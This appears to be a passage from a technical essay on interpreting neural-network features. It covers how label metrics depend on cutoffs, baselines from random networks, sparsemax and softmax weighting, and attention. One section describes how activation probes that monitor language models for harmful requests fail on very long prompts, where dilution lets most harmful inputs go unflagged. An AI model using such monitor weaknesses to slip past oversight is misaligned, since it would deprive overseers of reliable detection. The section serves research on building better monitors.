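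Only correlation, AUPRC, F1, IoU and cosine similarity passed. Precision failed because a wider label, such as "dog, wolf or fat cat", never lowers it. This weakness affects the common practice of checking a label by showing people only the inputs that activate a unit most, which measures precision alone. Recall failed because removing labels at random doesn't change it on average. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction of the activation.) Comparing mean activations failed for a similar reason, and CCMAS probably shares that weakness.

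A measure that needs no cutoff can still be insensitive to large changes in the labels. AUROC, the chance that a token with the property outranks one without it, is about 0.95 for the bridge latent. If half the bridge tokens lost their labels, AUROC would change by only about 0.0002, because the 500 relabelled tokens would join about a million others without the property. AUPRC would fall from 0.61 to 0.30. Correlation would fall by about 29%, because it is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\pi}$ when $\pi$ is small.

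The choice of sample can also make a good measure fail. Correlation stopped passing when half the sample came from a unit's strongest activations and half from random inputs. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues had used this sampling method with a related measure.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose correct labels they knew, such as those in a network's output layer. They scored each measure by how well it ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation scored 0.88, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU both 0.81, and precision alone 0.67. F1 and IoU did worse than correlation even though the researchers had tuned the activation cutoff on a sample of units. They suggest that cutoffs discard useful information, and that no single cutoff suits every unit.

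These results are a good reason to prefer correlation or AUPRC for choosing between labels. But neither metric determines how high a score must be for a label to count as correct, so we still have to set the reliability bar.

### What random networks can score

One way to set that bar is to measure how an untrained network scores. This applies the idea of a probe's control task to the network itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to predict which tokens would activate that latent. In many settings, the predictions were about as good for the random copies as for the trained models.

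They were near chance only in a control where the same word received a different random vector each time it appeared. A network with random weights still turns each word into a consistent pattern, so an SAE can learn latents for individual words. But the random networks' latents tended to be active on only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents covered more varied tokens in later layers, as we would expect if their contents were more abstract.

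So the labels in a random network can be correct. If a latent is active only on the word "river", then "the word 'river'" describes it well, and an informational theorist could even accept that the latent represents the word. But a high score doesn't show that training produced the latent or that the latent does anything useful.

Several interpretability researchers accepted this study's results but thought the automated labelling process partly explained them, according to a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail to learn anything from trained models. They also note that Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer model, and their own results showed a larger difference in small models than in large ones.

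Simon and Zou's baseline shows that the right cutoff depends on the kind of label. When they shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs, no latent passed the cutoff for any Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds were strongly associated with individual amino acids. An F1 above 0.5 is therefore good evidence that a latent depends on what the model learned if the latent is for a binding site, but much weaker evidence if it responds to a single amino acid.

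A baseline can randomise the SAE instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on ordinary language models while keeping some of the SAE's weights at or near their random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72, so the usual scores are poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. But the restricted SAEs were still partly trained. In one version, each direction could move up to about 37° from its starting value (a cosine similarity of 0.8), which is enough to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to the starting one.

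*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns such comparisons into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomised networks and counts how many, $k$, score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

If none of 99 random networks scores as well as the real one, $p$ is 0.01. But among 10,000 latents that are no different from random ones, about 100 would reach that level by chance. One remedy is to compare each real latent with the best-scoring latent in each random network. The researcher should also choose settings for the random networks in the same way as for the real one. For example, if a label passed at the best of five activation cutoffs, the researcher should also use the best of five for each random network.

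This sets a minimum based on evidence instead of a round number such as 0.5, but meeting that minimum may not be enough. For a complex concept, random networks may score close to zero, so a latent with an F1 of 0.05 could beat all of them without tracking the concept well enough to be named after it.

### What a cutoff-proof label would have to show

If a label scores poorly at a new cutoff but no other label scores better, the latent is only a less reliable guide at that level. If another label does score better, it is unclear what the latent represents. Suppose that 10,000 of the million tokens in the bridge example are about the city's sights, including the 1,000 about the bridge, and that most of the latent's other activations fall on tokens about these sights.

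| Activation above | Active on the bridge | Active on other sights | Active on everything else | F1 for "the bridge" | F1 for "sights of the city" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 40% | 0.05% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 70% | 3% | 0.001% | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 29% | 0.07% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.06 |

"Sights of the city" has a higher F1 score than "the bridge" at a cutoff of 0, but a lower one at 2 and 5. Part of this reversal comes from how F1 is calculated. When only 1,000 tokens are active, a label that covers 10,000 can't score above 0.18, even if it fits every active token. F1 favours labels that cover about as many tokens as the latent is active on, so raising the cutoff favours narrower labels.

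The activity rates are more informative, because they don't depend on how common each topic is. The latent responds more often to the bridge than to other sights at every cutoff, and more often to other sights than to unrelated text. A researcher who wants a label that holds at different cutoffs should report such rates across the latent's whole range, include the most plausible rival labels, and repeat the comparison on new text and random networks. On these figures, the label "active mainly on the bridge, and weakly on other sights of the city" would fit at all three cutoffs, but "bridge detector" would not, because it omits the sights that account for most of the latent's weak activity.

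## What attention-like weighting does to a cutoff

With most of the cutoffs considered so far, whether the bridge latent counts as active depends only on its own score. A JumpReLU cutoff of 2, for example, stays at 2 whatever else the text is about. Attention-like weighting scores several candidates against a query, a vector that encodes what to look for, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. A feature's weight can therefore fall below a cutoff because another candidate's score rose, even though the feature's own score hasn't changed.

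### Softmax and sparsemax

The usual way to convert scores into weights is softmax, which gives a candidate with score $z_i$ the weight

$$\text{softmax}_i(z) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

As Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, observe, softmax never gives any candidate a weight of exactly zero. People who want a short list of candidates therefore often choose a cutoff and discard the weights below it. Martins and Astudillo's alternative, sparsemax, produces zeros by itself. It picks the weights $p$ that lie as close as possible to the scores:

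$$\min_p \; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - z_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i = 1,\;\; p_i \geq 0.$$

To solve this, let $\tau$ be the multiplier for the requirement that the weights sum to one. For any candidate with a positive weight, setting the derivative to zero gives $p_i = z_i - \tau$. A candidate has zero weight if its score is no higher than $\tau$. Together, these give

$$p_i = \max(0,\; z_i - \tau).$$

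If $k$ candidates have positive weights, those weights add up to the sum of the $k$ highest scores minus $k\tau$. This total has to be 1, so

$$\tau = \frac{z_{(1)} + \dots + z_{(k)} - 1}{k},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ is the highest score, $z_{(2)}$ the next highest, and so on. The right $k$ is the largest one for which the $k$th score is above the resulting $\tau$.

Suppose a passage scores 1.2 for the bridge, 0.9 for fog and 0.1 for cooking. Keeping all three concepts would give $\tau = (2.2 - 1)/3 = 0.4$, which is above cooking's score, so cooking drops out. Keeping only the bridge and fog gives $\tau = (2.1 - 1)/2 = 0.55$. The weights are then 0.65 for the bridge, 0.35 for fog and 0 for cooking.

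If a fourth concept, ferries, is added with a score of 1.8, fog's weight drops to zero, although its score is still 0.9. Keeping three concepts would give a threshold of about 0.97, which is above fog's score, so only two are kept and the threshold is $\tau = (3.0 - 1)/2 = 1.0$.

| Concept | Score | Sparsemax without ferries | Sparsemax with ferries | Softmax without ferries | Softmax with ferries |
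|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferries | 1.8 | – | 0.80 | – | 0.47 |
| Bridge | 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Fog | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Cooking | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Softmax gives fog a weight of 0.19. The ratio of two softmax weights depends only on those two items' scores, so fog has 74% of the bridge's weight whether or not ferries are in the list. But another item with a high enough score can make both weights negligible. If ferries scored 6, fog's weight would be 0.006, and a cutoff of 0.01 would exclude it.

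The formula for $\tau$ implies a simple rule for when sparsemax drops a concept. A concept with score $s$ gets zero weight exactly when its rivals' leads over it add up to at least 1:

$$\sum_j \max(0,\; z_j - s) \geq 1.$$

Before ferries are added, only the bridge scores higher than fog, with a lead of 0.3. Ferries add a lead of 0.9, for a total of 1.2. Several small leads have the same effect as one large one. If the dictionary had four near-identical entries for the bridge, each scoring 1.2 and leading fog by 0.3, their leads would also total 1.2, and fog would get zero weight even without ferries. An SAE's settings affect how finely it splits a concept into latents, so they could determine whether fog gets any weight.

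The 1 in this rule has no fixed meaning either. Doubling all three original scores changes the weights to 0.8 for the bridge and 0.2 for fog, while multiplying the original scores by four gives fog a weight of zero. So sparsemax does have a cutoff, but its position depends on the scale of the scores and on which other scores are present.

Moving all the scores up or down by the same amount, however, doesn't change the weights, as Martins and Astudillo show for both softmax and sparsemax. If we subtract 5 from the original scores, they become −3.8, −4.1 and −4.9, the threshold becomes −4.45, and the weights are still 0.65, 0.35 and 0. These scores might come from a passage about tax law that matches none of the concepts, but the bridge would still get most of the weight. If every concept matched equally badly, each would get an equal share. So we can't tell from the weights that no concept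 is present.

One remedy is to add a "none of these" candidate with a fixed score of 0. Sparsemax gives this candidate no weight with the original scores and all the weight with the lowered scores. But the fixed score brings back an absolute cutoff, which must be chosen or learned. If the only other candidate is a concept with score $t$, the concept's weight is zero for scores up to −1, then rises as $(t+1)/2$ until it reaches 1 at a score of 1.

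### An SAE built on sparsemax

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, use sparsemax in an SAE. They want to avoid choosing in advance how many latents should be active, as a TopK SAE requires, because a busy image may need more concepts than a simple one. The SAE treats the network's activation vector $x$ as a query and compares it with a list of learned concept vectors. If the matrix $C$ holds these vectors as columns, the reconstruction is

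$$\hat{x} = \text{sparsemax}\!\left(\frac{(x^\top W_Q)(C^\top W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) C^\top W_V,$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices and $d$ is the length of $x$. The same concept vectors determine both which concepts match and what each one adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises only the reconstruction error, with no separate penalty on the number or size of activations.

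The team trained one version on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, using ImageNet images and a dictionary of 49,152 concepts. Other versions used the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 concepts. They compared these with ReLU, gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

On text, the Sparsemax SAE had the lowest reconstruction error for all four dictionary sizes on both test collections. On OpenWebText, however, its normalised error was 0.005 with 3,072 concepts, 0.038 with 6,144 and 0.004 with 12,288. Adding concepts shouldn't make the best possible reconstruction worse, so the jump probably reflects a problem in training. TopK's errors follow the same pattern. Putting the reconstructions back into GPT-2 changed the model's prediction loss least for the Sparsemax SAE in seven of the eight comparisons. JumpReLU and gated SAEs did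 better in the eighth.

Wang and colleagues reconstructed CLIP's activations for images using only the few concepts that were most often active for a class, then checked whether CLIP could still classify the images. CLIP classified 67.3% of ImageNet images correctly using its original activations.

| SAE | 1 concept | 5 concepts | 50 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.1 | 15.8 | 34.9 | 63.7 |
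| ReLU with the attention architecture | 3.9 | 16.9 | 36.3 | 63.9 |
| Sparsemax with a standard encoder | 7.9 | 29.9 | 55.3 | 64.7 |
| Sparsemax SAE | 10.9 | 33.5 | 59.9 | 65.1 |
| BatchTopK | 1.6 | 15.6 | 58.5 | 61.1 |

Most of the gain over ReLU comes from sparsemax, and relatively little from the attention architecture. With 50 concepts, BatchTopK does nearly as well. The researchers' description of the test also suggests that they chose each image's concepts using its true class. If so, the choice itself carries information about that class, which might help explain why 50 concepts gave better results than CLIP's original activations on satellite images (47.8% against 38.6%). Wang and colleagues, though, take that result as a sign that the learned concepts generalise to unfamiliar kinds of image.

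On ImageNet, the Sparsemax SAE used an average of 24 concepts per sample. Wang and colleagues then retrained the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs to use 24 instead of 32. On food photographs, BatchTopK improved at every setting, while TopK improved at some and got worse at others. So sparsemax may be a reasonable way to estimate how many latents a reconstruction needs.

These tests don't show what a concept's weight means. A concept can serve several unrelated purposes in a good reconstruction, and the team didn't test whether CLIP or GPT-2 uses the individual concepts. They did find that the concepts responded to more uniform sets of images than concepts in the ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs did, with an average score of 0.35 against 0.16 for ReLU, the next best. But that is evidence about what activates a concept, as in the informational view, not about concepts that are outweighed by a rival.

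One of their failure cases looks like an example of such a loss. For a picture of children eating an apple, the three highest concepts were a baby, a cute girl and a girl playing, and the SAE did not pick out the apple. Near-duplicates can crowd out a different concept in this way, but the apple may simply have ranked fourth, or the SAE may have had no good concept for it.

The weights also can't measure how much of a concept is present. Because they sum to one, the reconstruction is always a weighted average of the concepts' output vectors. If the network's activation vector doubles in length without changing direction, every score doubles. Fog's weight in the earlier example then falls from 0.35 to 0.2, although the vector contains twice as much of every concept. An ordinary SAE could represent the change by doubling its activations.

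There is still a good argument for letting rivals affect a feature's activity. *Projecting Assumptions* points out that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, and it introduces SpaDE, an SAE that also uses sparsemax, for concepts that such boundaries fail to separate. If light and heavy rain lie at different distances along the same direction, a latent that becomes active at light rain will stay active at heavy rain. A rival latent whose score starts lower but rises faster can reduce the first latent's activity to zero at heavy rain, leaving it active only for light rain. That zero is correct because the same shower can't be both light and heavy. The argument doesn't apply to concepts that can appear in the same passage, such as fog and ferries, because a strong score for ferries gives no reason to think the fog has gone.

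### One score for a whole conversation

In monitoring, the rivals are often tokens, because an engineer usually wants one score for a whole conversation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared several ways of combining the tokens. One was the attention probe, which Kantamneni and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. It learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and computes

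$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j\, (v \cdot x_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot x_m}},$$

where $x_j$ is the activation vector at token $j$. The vector $v$ gives each token a score for the property, and $q$ determines how much that token counts.

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's response could cause substantial harm, such as requests for medical advice. Attention probes, plain averages and averages weighted by each token's own score did best. Taking the highest token score usually did worse, as did taking the highest average over any 40-token window. The researchers suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, which favours methods that take every token into account.

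A weighted average can dilute evidence that is concentrated in a few tokens of a long text. Suppose one token's attention score is 5 higher than every other token's, which makes its weight about 148 times as large as each of theirs. In a text of 100 tokens, it gets 60% of the weight. In a text of 10,000 tokens it gets 1.5%, and in one of 900,000 it gets less than 0.02%. Its activation vector is the same in all three texts, but its contribution to the final score almost disappears in the longest.

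Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that prompt length matters a lot. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Both the training prompts and the prompts used to choose the cutoff for flagging a request were short. The test included very long prompts, of which the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

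| How the probe combines tokens | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention in training, hard maximum in use | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard maximum in training and in use | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The ordinary attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed nearly nine in ten of the harmful ones. This is the opposite of Kramár and colleagues' claim that softmax weighting triggers too often on long contexts. The results better fit their other explanation, that a long context dilutes the signal when harmful content takes up only a small part of it.

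The hard maximum removes this dilution by using only the highest-scoring token for each of the probe's heads, which are separate sets of learned vectors. The probe then adds up the results. Longer texts now cause more false alarms, because every extra token is another chance to exceed the cutoff. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it, independently of the others, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of setting off the alarm, and a text of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Increasing the number of heads to 20 in a probe trained with the hard maximum raised its false-alarm rate on long prompts to 82%.

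Rolling windows are a compromise. The probe computes an attention-weighted average within each stretch of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j\,(v \cdot x_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}.$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights in a window cancels the softmax's total over the whole text, so each token's weight is relative only to the others in its window before the probe compares windows. A probe with this weighting performed nearly as well as an attention probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. An isolated high score also counts for less than it would under a hard maximum, unless its token has most of the weight in the window.

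The window's width is therefore another cutoff, because it determines which tokens compete. The best choice depends on the property. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that softmax and the hard maximum both let a few sensitive terms dominate, even in a harmless technical discussion. Their probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows, each 16 tokens long. These windows can overlap, so one extreme token could raise all eight scores, but the training also penalises uneven scores on harmless texts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe detected about 36% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong earlier probes. It did slightly worse than the best alternative on shorter conversations from McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes datasets.

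In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), the best way to combine tokens also varied with the behaviour and the data. This makes a general monitor harder to build, but it doesn't mean that the tokens' contents vary. In the Gemini experiments, monitors caught many requests they had missed when only the way of combining tokens changed, so the model's activations must have contained the relevant information. The misses are a fault in the monitor and aren't evidence that Gemini failed to represent the user's request.

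### Attention inside the model

A language model also uses attention in its own computations. Each of a layer's attention heads computes a query for the current token and a key for that token and every earlier one. The dot product of the query and a key measures how well they match. Softmax turns these scores into weights, which the head uses to combine information from the tokens. In attention, competing features affect the network's computation as well as a researcher's description of it.

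In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that attention allows language models to represent content in the relations between activation vectors, as well as in the direction of each vector. On a map, the distance between two dots may represent the distance between two cities, but only if someone uses it that way. Similarly, Mallory holds that a relation between two vectors can represent a relation between the things they stand for only if some operation uses it. In an attention head, the dot product is such an operation. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, which compress earlier information into a single state vector and have no operation for computing relations between the vectors for different words.

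This is a good reason to look for content in relations as well as in individual features. But softmax limits what a head can pass on, since scores of 3 and 1 produce the same weights as scores of 103 and 101. The weights can reflect that one token matches the query better than another, but not how well either matches in absolute terms. Showing that a head computes a relation also doesn't show what the relation represents. It represents something only if it corresponds to a relation between the contents, such as the one between a pronoun and the noun it refers to.

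Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, offer a way to connect attention with individual features. They take a latent's dictionary direction and multiply it by a head's query and key matrices in the next layer. This gives a vector $q_i$, for how the latent changes what its token looks for, and a vector $k_i$, for how it changes what its token offers to later ones. Ignoring constants, reconstruction error and the model's rescaling of its activation vectors, the score between token $t$ and an earlier token $s$ is then proportional to

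$$\sum_i \sum_j f_i(t)\, f_j(s)\; q_i \cdot k_j.$$

Each term in the score belongs to a pair of latents, one at each token. For example, a latent for pronouns at one token and a latent for people's names at another might together add 2 to the score.

The sum alone doesn't show how much that pair matters. If the name would otherwise score 1 and the only other token scores 2, adding 2 to the name's score raises its attention weight from 27% to 73%. If the other token scores 8, the same addition raises the weight from 0.1% to 0.7%. If the pair adds 2 to every token's score, the weights don't change. An effect threshold based on contributions to the score would treat all three cases alike. To find the effect, researchers have to subtract the latent's contribution from the activation vector, as Liu and Deng do, and recompute the weights with the other tokens present.

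A similar competition affects attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025 to trace how a language model produces its answer to a prompt. The nodes are mainly features active on that prompt, and the edges show how strongly they affect one another and the output. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune it. They convert the sizes of the effects on each node into shares that sum to one, and use these shares to estimate each feature's total influence on the output. They then rank the features by influence and keep as many from the top as they need to reach a chosen share of the total, typically 80%.

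As a simplified example, suppose three features affect the output directly, with strengths of 5, 4 and 1. The first two account for 90% of the total, which meets the cutoff, so they stay. If we add a fourth feature with a strength of 20, the two strongest features are now 20 and 5. Together they account for 83%, which also meets the cutoff, so the feature with a strength of 4 is pruned even though its effect hasn't changed. A feature's absence from a pruned graph is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use it. These graphs also hold attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt, so they don't show why a head attended to one token over another.

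Researchers have disagreed about how much attention weights explain. In 2019, Jain and Wallace reported that they could often give a text classifier very different attention weights without changing its prediction much. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that weights chosen separately for each input might not be ones that any trained model would produce, and that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. Both sides were mainly discussing small recurrent classifiers, but one difficulty remains, which is that an attention weight indicates how much a head draws on a token but not which of the token's many features made the difference.

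### When a rival sets a concept to zero

In the passage about a bridge in fog, ferries push fog's weight to zero. On the informational view, whether fog is still represented depends on which number is the vehicle. If it is fog's score, the ferries make no difference. If it is fog's weight, recall falls whenever foggy passages contain strong rivals. For example, if fog has a positive weight in 90 of 100 foggy passages, and adding ferries to 40 of those 90 pushes its weight to zero in each, recall drops from 90% to 50%. An informational theorist should therefore measure how well each number tracks fog before choosing one as the vehicle.

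If use determines content, it matters whether the network itself uses the weights. In a Sparsemax SAE, the competition for weight takes place in the researcher's tool, and the network's later layers still receive the original activation vector. A weight of zero therefore doesn't show that those layers ignore the fog. In an attention head, the network does use the weights, so a token with very little weight contributes very little through that head, though other heads may still carry the information.

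Defenders of the graded view can't keep the simplest reading of fog's weight, as the amount of fog, because the passage is as foggy as before. The weight can't be the probability that fog is present unless at most one of the concepts can be present. It could be fog's share of the passage's topics, but then the content would be that share rather than the fog. The score is still a better candidate for an amount, though that reading would need its own evidence.

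Fog's weight may have a single comparative content in every context, something like "how much fog stands out among these candidates". The phrase "tallest in the room" similarly keeps its meaning when someone taller walks in, even though it now applies to a different person. This reading would explain the zero without any change of content, and it fits the fact that lowering every score by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged. It is also simpler than saying, as a relativist might, that fog was represented relative to one set of rivals and not relative to another.

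An experiment could show whether a competing feature suppresses fog only in the SAE or also in the network. Researchers would write pairs of passages that differ only in whether they mention ferries, and ask the model a question that depends on the fog, such as whether someone on the bridge could see the far shore. Mentioning ferries changes the activation vector and may change fog's score, so they would first check that the score is about the same in both versions. Then they would subtract the fog direction at its ordinary strength, even where the SAE gives fog zero weight, and compare the effect on the model's answers with the effect of subtracting random directions of the same size.

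If subtracting the fog direction raises the error rate by 12 percentage points without ferries and 11 points with them, while subtracting random directions has almost no effect, then the network is relying on the fog direction in both versions, and the zero comes from the SAE's weighting. If the increases were instead 12 points and 1 point, the ferries would probably be suppressing the fog inside the network, or the model might be getting the answer from elsewhere. Researchers could test whether attention was responsible by changing the keys at the ferry tokens so that they attract less attention, while leaving the information those tokens supply unchanged. If the model then relied on the fog again, competition for attention had suppressed it.
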